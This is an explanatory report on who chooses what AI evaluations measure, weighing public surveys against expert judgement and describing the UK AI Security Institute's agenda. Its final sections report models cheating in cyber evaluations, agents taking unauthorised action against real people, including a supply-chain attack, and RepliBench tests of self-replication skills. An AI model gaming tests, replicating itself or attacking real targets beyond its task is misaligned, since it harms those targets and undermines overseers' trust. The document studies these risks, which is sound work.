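# Public Concerns and Expert Knowledge in Choosing What AI Evaluations Measure

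## What an AI evaluation is and who chooses what it measures

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Researchers usually give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The companies that develop AI systems run evaluations before they release a model, and nonprofits, universities and government agencies run others. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that buyers and policymakers mostly rely on published scores because they do not run their own tests, and that the European Union's AI Act uses test results to identify models that pose a systemic risk.

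Evaluators can't test everything people worry about, so someone has to set an evaluation agenda, a prioritized list of questions to test. The lay public, people with no professional expertise in AI or the field concerned, can say what matters to them, but they often name worries that no test of a model can measure. Experts know which harms are plausible and measurable, but they may overlook what affected people see every day. In practice, evaluators rarely choose explicitly between public and expert priorities. Whoever builds the test sets the agenda, and most builders are AI researchers.

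The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, is a standard example. A model's short answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the stored one, and the makers treat the total score as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models.

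Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses. A health service that plans to offer its patients a chatbot, for example, might recruit security specialists, nurses and patients who speak different languages, give them rules and a list of what counts as a failure, and let them try to draw dangerous advice or private data out of the system. One tester might pose as a frightened parent, and another might keep the same conversation going for an hour. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* for including both professionals and members of the public, because professionals mount the sophisticated attacks and the public runs into failures that the professionals did not think to look for.

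The health service could also study people using the chatbot. Schwartz and colleagues call this field testing. Hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks under semi-controlled conditions, and evaluators record the conversations and what the people do afterwards. In such a test, an accurate answer can still be a bad result if patients read it and stay at home when they should have gone to hospital.

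Schwartz and colleagues sort the effects of AI by their distance from the model. First-order effects are the immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, and some risks, such as users relying too much on a system, are hard to elicit with a benchmark task. However, the testing hubs the paper proposes did not exist when it was written, and its authors concede that feedback from thousands of testers is not enough by itself to draw conclusions about democracy or the workforce.

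### From a worry to a score

Turning a concern into an evaluation result takes five steps. Somebody names the concern, defines it, operationalises it (turns it into something people can observe and score), collects data, and interprets the score. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) use a method from the social sciences to work through the middle steps for the concern that a chatbot produces text demeaning to social groups.

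An evaluator testing whether a model demeans social groups first has to decide which groups to consider. If the evaluator chooses women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, every other group gets lower priority. The evaluator then has to decide what counts as demeaning. Scholars of language and social psychology can identify recognisable patterns, such as equating a group with animals or with a disease. A person with a disability might object that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". These are arguments about meaning, and people can take part in them without writing code.

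To operationalise the definition, the evaluator counts the instances of each pattern and adds up the counts. The evaluator could give the counting to sociolinguists, who are good at spotting patterns; to members of the groups, who know the insult from experience; or to crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and are probably the cheapest. There is no reason to expect all three to reach the same total.

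Then the evaluator needs outputs to count, and must choose which kinds of conversation to draw them from. Evaluators often choose whatever is convenient. Bean and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the benchmarks in their review used readily available material. They give the example of maths questions from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

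How a score should be interpreted depends on the test's validity, the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence on validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Problems with validity often start with the definition of what is being measured. Most of the benchmarks came with a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Developers of a test for "harmlessness", for example, have to choose one of many meanings, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which one they chose.

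AI researchers make most of these choices, often without noticing. Wallach and colleagues criticise the field for tending to go straight from a broad concern to a measuring instrument without fully defining what it measures. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. When nobody writes down the full definition, only people who can read the instrument can dispute it.

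*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that the organisation maintaining a benchmark later decides how to weight the capabilities, how hard to make the questions and when to retire the test. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for journalists and policymakers, says that the goals of AI researchers, rather than those of the public, have historically driven what benchmarks measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites Kraft's earlier analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions and that several asked disproportionately about men and Western locations.

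Companies decide much of the rest of what evaluations measure. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers and outsiders reported about evaluations of social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental effects, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation). The 186 reports that developers published with their models averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. Part of that gap must come from the method, because the study included developers' reports even when they didn't cover social impacts, but found outside evaluations by searching for those topics. The interviews are stronger evidence of companies' influence. One person at a for-profit developer said that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

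Lack of time can limit what outside evaluators measure, even though they are freer to choose in principle. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received only four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. For lack of time, SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and left out some of what it might have measured.

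### "AI will take my job"

An accounts clerk might say, "AI will take my job," a worry that turns up regularly in opinion surveys. The concern already has a name, but it is harder to define, because "my job" could mean the tasks she does all day, her post at this firm or the whole occupation, and "take" could mean dismissal, fewer hours or lower pay.

Only the tasks in a job are suited to testing a model. An evaluator could collect 500 old invoices, have the model match them to orders, and score the matches against what the firm's clerks did. That would show how often the model gets the work right and at what price. A field test could also show whether clerks who use the model get through more invoices in a week. Neither test would show how the employer responds, since a firm with faster clerks might cut jobs, or keep everyone and take on more customers.

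Early AI systems did well on radiology benchmarks, and Aspen Digital says this may have discouraged people from training as radiologists, worsening an existing shortage. Radiologists are still needed. The scores may have been accurate, but they measured performance on a narrow task, and people read them as a forecast for the whole occupation.

Finding out whether AI is taking clerks' jobs requires tracking employment, vacancies and wages among clerks over time and comparing them with those in similar occupations that AI has barely reached, because a recession could also shrink clerical work. Schwartz and colleagues give a very similar question, how productivity gains from AI will transform different categories of employment, as an example of one that benchmarking cannot answer but the evaluation of whole programmes might. Such evidence arrives after the jobs have gone, which is too late to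 prevent their loss.

Some of the public's worry about AI would remain even with perfect data. Suppose the data showed that 10,000 clerks had lost their jobs to AI and that bookkeeping had become cheaper for a million small firms because of it. Measurement can't settle whether that is a good trade or what the firms owe the clerks.

The clerk's sentence contains three separate questions, which debates about evaluation often merge. The first is what matters, which people answer by weighing values. A survey can collect their answers, and so can a deliberative forum, where ordinary people, usually chosen to be representative, receive briefings, question experts and discuss the issue before giving their views. The second is what could plausibly happen. Answering it requires a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what result. In the clerk's case,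 the steps are that the AI model learns to match invoices, the software costs less than a salary, and the employer prefers savings to growth. Any of these steps might not happen, and people who know accounting firms can say which is least likely. The third is what evaluators can measure, which is a question for people who know how to build tests.

People can easily mistake what they know how to measure for what matters. Reuel and colleagues found that sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention of all the social impacts they examined. Two interviewees gave reasons that have little to do with how badly people are harmed. One, a developer, said that people know better how to measure sensitive content than the other categories, which are "fairly nebulous". The other said that companies fear for their reputations.

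The reverse is true of environmental impact. Developers evidently can report it, because they used to, but their reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said the subject had become "touchy". Reuel and colleagues left society-level impacts, including labour effects and inequality, out of the comparison because these depend on how people deploy a model. That is sensible for a study of developers' reports, but it excludes the clerk's worry before any scoring begins.

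### Who knows what

If the questions are different, perhaps different people should answer them. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) argues for this using the example of an aeroplane. A manufacturer needs structural engineers to judge whether the plane is strong enough and passengers to judge whether it is comfortable. Kahn and Kohli like this example because it treats both groups as experts and ranks neither above the other.

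Some researchers distinguish domain experts, who have professional training, from "experiential experts", who know a situation because they or people close to them live in it. For AI evaluation, it helps to divide the trained group into domain experts and evaluation experts. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the field in which people use the AI, as a doctor or an election official does. Evaluation experts know how to build a valid test of an AI system. A cardiologist can recognise a dangerous answer about chest pain but not know how many questions a fair test needs or how to word them.

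Lived experience, the knowledge people gain from being subject to a system or living in the conditions it affects, also differs from lay opinion, although people often treat the two as the same. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) insist on the difference in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Their main case, taken from Brian Wynne, concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after Chernobyl fallout contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved over the fells, and they had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice, but Collins and Evans argue that the farmers knew more than the scientists in some respects.

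Collins and Evans grade expertise by what it lets a person do. Someone with contributory expertise can add to the science itself, while someone with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with the specialists. Most people, on most subjects, have neither. The farmers had contributory expertise without formal credentials. Collins and Evans therefore call the phrase "lay expertise" an oxymoron, because people like the farmers are experts, and they come in small groups rather than being spread through the population. They also hold that a scientist outside her own specialism has no more technical authority than any other citizen. That ought to worry a machine-learning researcher who works alone on a test of medical advice.

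Collins and Evans also say that two bodies of expertise can be combined if only one side learns the other's language, and that in Cumbria the scientists should have done so. Citizens without special knowledge keep their rights as stakeholders, but Collins and Evans treat those as political rights, separate from technical input. A sheep farmer, for example, speaks as an expert on grazing and as a citizen on whether Britain should have nuclear power.

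The division of labour is less tidy than the aeroplane comparison suggests, as Kahn and Kohli's own fieldwork shows. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash aid. Privacy and development specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could re-identify people in the data. Kahn went to rural villages and asked people to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, but got blank stares. So the researchers used pictures and stories to explain what the records contain, and asked how people would feel if a spouse or the whole village saw theirs. The villagers then had a lot to say, mostly about the people around them. Privacy had looked like a subject for specialists, as wing strength is, but part of it turned out to be a question for the public. The researchers could not have known that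 in advance, and learned it only by asking a second set of questions.

Engineers can also agree on what counts as a broken wing without consulting passengers, but evaluators have no such agreement about harm. When a disabled reader gets "inspirational" added to the list of demeaning patterns, she changes what the evaluation measures. This also poses a difficulty for Collins and Evans, because choosing which social groups to count is a political decision within a technical one.

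Passengers also choose to board. Kahn and Kohli count people who do not or cannot use a technology among the experiential experts, along with people who live near large computing facilities. If the accounts clerk's employer buys the software and she never uses it, she is in a similar position, closer to someone who lives under the flight path than to a passenger. The aeroplane's designers in the analogy never ask the people who live there.

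Someone also has to decide which experts to invite, and Kahn and Kohli leave that question open. They observe that nearly 60 domain experts from industry, academia, civil society and government drew up an influential framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI, and that no experiential experts were among them. Reuel and colleagues took their seven categories from that framework, so even their search for gaps in what developers report began with a list that professionals had written.

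## How the worries of the public and of experts differ

If professionals choose which harms to test, it matters how closely their worries match the public's. A few studies have asked both groups the same questions, or tried to.

### Surveys of both groups

The largest of these comparisons comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues compare 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and their answers were weighted to match the population. The experts live in the US and had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. There is no census of AI experts to weight against, so the expert percentages describe only the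 people who replied.

Respondents rated their concern about each problem on a list. In this table, "highly concerned" means that they chose "extremely" or "very" concerned.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
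| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |

The public and experts differ most on general questions about mood and personal benefit. They often differ less on specific harms, and they don't differ on bias. The big disagreements over harms are about jobs (31 points) and human connection (20 points). Both groups worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much, and only about one in ten people in each group expects AI to be good for elections.

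Even on jobs, experts are sometimes as pessimistic as the public, or more so. About three-quarters of each group expect fewer jobs for cashiers, and experts are almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

More recent polling covers only the public, so nobody can tell from it whether the gap has narrowed since 2024. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 51% of US adults were extremely or very concerned that AI will make people worse at doing things on their own, and that a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

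The experts in a smaller study were gloomier. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compare 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals working on AI) with 212 members of the public. They collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap survey responses. Most respondents were European, and more than half were Millennials. When asked, "In its current state, how do you perceive the impact of AI on society?", 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners answered negatively. For the longer term, such as the next ten years, the figures were 77% and 51%.

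Only 33% of these practitioners took a favourable view of the longer term, whereas 56% of Pew's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The questions were slightly different and the countries were not the same, but with a 23-point gap, "what experts think" depends a good deal on which experts answered. Still, in both studies the experts were more hopeful than the public, and both groups' top worries included inaccurate or misleading information.

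Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compare 330 US adults with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The list includes chief executives, researchers, artists and political advisers, so "expert" describes them loosely. The adults typed in their own hopes and fears, while the researchers identified those of the influential people by sorting passages from their published interviews. Someone who worries about job losses but talked to *Time* about copyright instead is therefore counted as worried about copyright.

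Subject to that weakness, reduced employment was the most common theme for both groups. The public then raised better medical care, irresponsible uses of AI, and misinformation, while the influential people talked about privacy, the need for regulation, and conflict between countries. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on regulation serves to deflect attention from a focus on making money. But coded magazine interviews can't show a motive, and people might also ask for regulation because they share the public's fear of AI getting out of control.

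### Harms that lay people name for themselves

Pew's respondents could rate only the worries Pew listed. In *Particip-AI*, an early attempt to do without such a list, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the US to describe uses and harms of AI in their own words. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups.

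Each person read about an imaginary product, "Tech-X", that resembled the chatbots and image generators of the time, and then about a far more capable version five to ten years in the future. They listed tasks that each version could do and picked the one they thought would change most. For that task, they described the benefits, the harms if someone misused the technology, and the harms if it worked badly. They said who would suffer most and rated the severity of the harm on an eight-point scale. Then they imagined that nobody ever built it, described what people would lose and gain, and decided whether developers should go ahead.

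Someone who picks medical diagnosis, for example, has to think separately about a criminal stealing patients' data, a wrong diagnosis, and patients continuing to wait for a human doctor. A poll question about whether AI in medicine is worrying would combine these three concerns.

Three researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into categories, and GPT-4, an AI model, sorted the rest with moderate to substantial agreement. When people described misuse, 35% of answers mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, misinformation or damage to mental health, and 33% mentioned economic harm. When they described the technology working badly, 34% mentioned economic harm and 30% mentioned physical harm.

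Mun and colleagues compared these answers with a list of social impacts that experts, Solaiman and colleagues, had published in 2023, and found much overlap. The lay respondents added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions, and stalled progress, or described them in more detail. For example, one person thought that a failing medical AI would make people trust medical professionals less. But lay respondents seldom mentioned harm to the environment or the working conditions of people who label data for AI systems, both of which were on the experts' list.

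These additions are hard to turn into tests of a model. An evaluator can measure how often a model misdiagnoses a rash, but would have to follow patients for months to learn whether a misdiagnosis made them less willing to see a doctor. The lay respondents mostly described later consequences of the model's output, which Schwartz and colleagues would call second- or third-order effects.

The answers also suggest different priorities for evaluators depending on whether they count mentions or average the severity ratings. Only 2% of the responses about misuse, or roughly six people, mentioned lost progress, but those people gave their harms an average severity of 7.5 out of 8, the highest of any category. Economic harm came up far more often but had an average severity of 5.4.

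Of the participants, 83% wanted developers to go ahead with the use they had chosen. Their views on how bad it would be to go without it predicted this preference better than the harms they expected from building it. A list of concerns alone would not show that a person can name a serious harm and still want the product.

### Do lay people lack information?

One explanation for the gaps is that the public would share experts' worries if it knew as much. There is some evidence for this. In 2024, 98% of the experts but only a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot, according to the full Pew Research Center report (2025). Knowledge of self-driving vehicles probably also plays a part in the disagreement over truck drivers. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study, reports that 51% of experts think AI would do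 a better job than people who drive for a living, compared with 19% of the public.

The gap over job losses also partly reflects different forecasts. Among the public, 64% expect fewer jobs and 56% are highly concerned. If experts' concern were proportional to their forecasts in the same way, about 34% of them would be highly concerned, but only 25% are. This suggests that differing forecasts account for more than half of the 31-point gap. The estimate is rough because the published totals don't show whether the people who expect fewer jobs are the same people who are highly concerned. The experts' different forecasts also don't necessarily reflect better information, since nobody yet knows how AI will affect employment over 20 years.

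Other results fit poorly with the idea that ignorance drives public worry in general. The public and experts agree closely about bias and inaccurate information. Nearly a third of the lay respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other lay respondents. That comparison included only about 60 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. In Moreira and colleagues' sample, people who knew more about AI were more hopeful, but people in jobs that require long training were less hopeful.

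The direct test would be to give lay people the experts' information and ask them again. None of these studies did so.

### Do they weigh the same facts differently?

Practitioners know more than the public about how models are trained, but that knowledge doesn't settle some of the questions on which the two groups differ, such as what a company owes the people whose writing it uses. Loakman and Lin asked both groups whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available material without explicit informed consent. Among the public, 90% were against it and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners.

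Lay people differ among themselves in the same way. Two of Mun and colleagues' participants thought that some people would find it harder to get around without AI-assisted transport. One wanted developers to build it because those people would otherwise miss out on independence. The other didn't want it built, because without it human workers would keep their jobs.

The best-known evidence for this explanation long predates today's AI. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises a study in which he and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, college students and a small group of risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Yet both lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year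 than anything else on the list.

The experts' rankings closely followed expected annual deaths. Lay judgements also varied with how much dread a hazard inspired, whether people could control their exposure, whether the hazard could cause a catastrophe, and whether the people who bore the risk were the ones who benefited. Slovic concluded that the lay idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts' assessments tend to leave out.

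Applying Slovic's findings to job loss and AI is plausible but still a guess, because none of the AI surveys measured dread, control and fairness for each worry. The accounts clerk has no control over whether her employer buys the software, and the savings go to somebody else. In Pew's full report, 59% of US adults and 46% of experts said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

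Critics doubt how much respect the public's judgements of risk deserve. In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied that ordinary people often simply get the facts wrong. When a hazard stirs strong feelings, they picture the worst outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. A government that follows their fears may spend money where it saves few lives.

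Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) and found little good evidence that experts and the public judge risks differently, or that experts judge them more accurately. Some of the studies compared experts and laypeople who also differed in social and demographic traits known to affect how people judge risk.

Sunstein's reply matters most when the question is how likely a harm is. If the public dreads a kind of attack that specialists know to be nearly impossible, evaluators shouldn't spend a year testing for it. His argument is much weaker against the 90% who object to training without consent, because they aren't making a prediction. It also doesn't apply to concerns about fairness. Someone who objects that one group takes the risk and another gets the profit may have estimated both probabilities correctly.

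### Do the two groups have different lives?

Rowe and Wright's objection applies to the AI surveys too. Most of the experts expect to gain personally from AI and most of the public don't, which could affect what each group worries about. Experts who had used a chatbot were also more likely to have found it extremely or very helpful (61%, compared with 33% of users among the public). Loakman and Lin speculate that practitioners' well-paid jobs give them a conflict of interest over training data, since using it freely speeds up their research and perhaps their careers.

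Expertise alone doesn't explain the gaps between the public and experts, because experts' own answers differ by employer and gender. Among the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed, 60% of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Male experts were also much more likely than female experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% compared with 36%).

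The experts include fewer women than men because AI conferences attract more men, but this explains very little of the gap between experts and the public on at least one worry, the loss of human connection. McClain and colleagues found high concern about it among 45% of female experts and 63% of women in the public, and among 35% of male experts and 52% of men in the public. The gap is 18 points among women and 17 among men, hardly smaller than the overall gap of 20.

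Race is harder to check, because too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their views separately. Income and job security could matter even more, but the published comparisons don't adjust for them.

The evidence favours a mix of explanations that varies by worry. Differences in information plausibly explain why the public and experts disagree about truck drivers, and differences in values plausibly explain why they disagree about consent. Self-interest is probably part of why people who build AI expect it to benefit them. Public ignorance is the weakest general explanation, although it would give experts the easiest justification for setting the agenda alone.

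### Limits of surveys as a guide to agendas

A worry's rank depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. Moreira and colleagues asked the same people in two ways. When participants typed in their own hopes and fears, employment was by far the most common theme. Later, the researchers showed them pairs of statements from a set of 40, all drawn from the interviews with influential people. They asked participants to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and say what they wished "we" had spent money on. "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" ranked sixth, and none of the top ten statements was about losing jobs.

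By then the participants had also read the views of at least five of the influential people, which may have affected their choices.

Small changes in wording also seem to matter. "Avoid creating AI that can be used to cause violence" came fifth of the 40, while "Avoid using AI to develop novel pathogens" came 34th, although releasing a pathogen on purpose is violence. Removing bias from AI-supported hiring came 30th. More than half of the public in Pew's survey was highly concerned about bias, but Pew's respondents could be highly concerned about everything at once, whereas Moreira's had to choose. A statement about evaluation itself, that it should use real-world data instead of simulated measurements, came 38th. Perhaps people didn't care about it or couldn't tell what it meant.

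The options a survey offers also limit what it can show about public concerns. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 21% of US adults were extremely or very concerned about people missing opportunities because they are too reluctant to use AI. Few people would be likely to raise that worry unprompted, and Pew has a figure for it because the survey asked. The same caution applies to the 2023 public ranking of AI risks for OpenAI and to Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI. Results also depend on who counts as the public, since a sample of English speakers who take surveys online leaves out many of the people AI affects.

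Even with a perfectly worded survey, an evaluator would still have to decide what to test. Pew's two groups share the worry about inaccurate information most strongly, and an evaluator could test whether a model invents court cases, gives the wrong dose of a medicine, repeats a rumour about polling places or agrees with a user who is mistaken. Each test needs different questions and different people to judge the answers, and 66% concern is no reason to start with any particular one. An evaluator also can't learn from that figure which of these tests already exist, or whether another one would add new information.

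A low rank is also a poor reason to leave something out. If evaluators followed the ranking of 40 statements, they would put pathogens near the bottom and might stop the kind of biological testing that SecureBio does. But the participants chose between short phrases that didn't explain how an attacker might use a model or how many people could die. Someone who knows biology has to judge whether a model could help a person make a pathogen, and nobody asked the participants to judge that.

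## The expert-set agenda of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable AI models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Officials and specialists drew up its evaluation agenda, so its work gives a good idea of what experts test when they make most of the choices.

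### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in 2023 as a small unit in the UK's science and technology department. In its first progress report, the unit, then called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), argued that a neutral third party should develop evaluations, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

The institute's expert advisory board started with seven members. Two were AI researchers, three were national security officials (including the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency), and one was an entrepreneur who represented the prime minister in preparing an international summit on AI safety. The seventh, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a practising family doctor who served as a domain expert and could speak about how people use AI in everyday medicine. The initial board included no patients or other lay members.

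The Taskforce also needed people who could test models. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Over the next 11 weeks, the Taskforce hired more and signed up outside partners. One partner, ARC Evals, had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt. Another, Trail of Bits, was a cybersecurity firm. Partners like these already knew how to study particular risks, so in choosing them the Taskforce was partly choosing what to measure.

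The wider list of topics came from a paper that the government published before the summit. According to techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, the paper's four areas became the focus of testing before release: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, and the safeguards that companies put on their models. The Taskforce had by then become the AI Safety Institute. Its first published results, announced in AISI's *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards. They did not cover societal impacts, the area closest to most of the worries in opinion surveys.

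In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes the change as a stronger focus on security risks, including those that affect national security. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It still describes its advisory board as made up of leaders in national security and machine learning.

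### What AISI tests and why

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of work on more than 30 models. It lists six domains: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the skills a model needs to work autonomously, loss of human control, safeguards, and societal impacts.

The stated criteria for choosing these domains are broad. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that the institute concentrates on the most advanced systems so that progress does not take the country by surprise. Severity is another criterion, since AISI aims its research at "the most serious emerging risks". AISI calls a catastrophic loss of control over AI uncertain, but says that it deserves close attention because it would be so severe. Sunstein criticised ordinary people for dwelling on the worst outcome, whereas here specialists deliberately give it extra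 weight. That choice is defensible, but it depends on values as much as on facts.

For societal impacts, AISI also looks for effects closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This criterion, like Reuel and colleagues' comparison, leaves out most of the accounts clerk's worries. AISI later came a little closer to her question. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models increase workers' productivity on common tasks. But like a field test of invoice matching, the study couldn't show whether she would keep her job.

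### Why leave the choice to experts?

The best argument for letting experts choose what to evaluate is that some dangers involve steps that only a specialist can see. Most people can understand the fear that AI will help a terrorist release a virus, but to test for it, an evaluator needs a threat model, which is a description of what the terrorist would have to do and where an AI model might help.

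AISI's biology evaluations follow such a sequence. The model answers more than 280 open-ended questions about scientific knowledge. In another evaluation, it has to find DNA sequences in online databases and assemble them into a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. Then the model writes step-by-step laboratory instructions, which automated graders score from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the instructions lack something essential. AISI checked the scores by having some of the procedures tried in a laboratory. Finally, the model has to help troubleshoot failed experiments, sometimes using a photograph of a petri dish.

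The separate tests matter because a model can pass one and fail another. In AISI's tests, models could find the DNA sequences but struggled to put them together in the right order, while the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems. AISI also found that non-experts who used AI to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version as people who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). A member of the public worried about bioterrorism would have had little reason to suggest a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

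Losing control of AI is also a worry that experts share with the public. Moreira and colleagues' participants ranked preventing AI from destroying humanity near the top. Experts added a way to test part of this risk. AISI's RepliBench measures the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, with tasks such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of its 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks are simpler than their real equivalents, and models still did badly at the later steps, such as keeping a copy running.

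So expertise is a very strong reason to have experts write the tests, but a weaker reason to have them choose the goals. People can say that preventing a pandemic matters more to them than preventing fraud without knowing what a plasmid is.

A second argument for letting experts set the agenda is the need for secrecy. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon could also help someone make one. It also keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results. Neither reason prevents a discussion about whether biology should come before fraud, and AISI publishes its list of domains. However, AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its research objectives either, so outsiders can't see everything on the agenda that they might want to dispute.

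Time also limits how much evaluators can consult the public. The Taskforce wrote its first report eight weeks before the summit it was preparing for. Models also change while evaluators are deciding what to ask. In AISI's 2025 data, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled about every eight months, and in 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up. An evaluator with a few days before a release, as SecureBio had with Astra, can't convene a deliberative forum first. But AISI, which has existed since 2023 and has surveyed thousands of people on other questions, can consult the public about its priorities once a year and let specialists handle the releases in between.

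### A simulated attack on a network

A simulated network attack with 32 steps is the clearest example of a test that only specialists could have designed. It takes place on a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a real target. The model has to get through the network without human help.

AISI explains the method using a different range, in which the attacker must find nine "flags", short pieces of text hidden in the network. To reach each flag, the model must find and exploit a series of weaknesses. The results published in 2025 cover the first three flags, each attempted separately. Models increasingly reached the easiest flag but seldom the other two.

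Performance improved a lot in 2026. AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges, then reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Soon after, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish.

An opinion poll could have shown AISI that people worry about hackers, but not which weaknesses to put in the network, in what order, or how to distinguish a model that is nearly able to finish from one that is stuck. How much computing power to allow is also a technical decision with large effects. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. In July 2026, it also reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which evaluators have to recognise before they can interpret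 the scores.

However, expert control of these tests does affect other people. AISI disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A later post examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the real targets depend on. Those targets had no say in whether AISI ran the test or what precautions it took. Collins and Evans would call the targets' claim to a say political rather than technical, but it still concerns how experts run an evaluation. AISI has since changed its security arrangements.

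### Emotional reliance and human influence

The Taskforce also planned broader evaluations. In September 2023 it announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would join it on secondment to help develop "a range of social evaluations" for frontier models. They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that ran the 2023 public ranking of AI risks for OpenAI and built the Weval platform for tests written by communities and domain experts.

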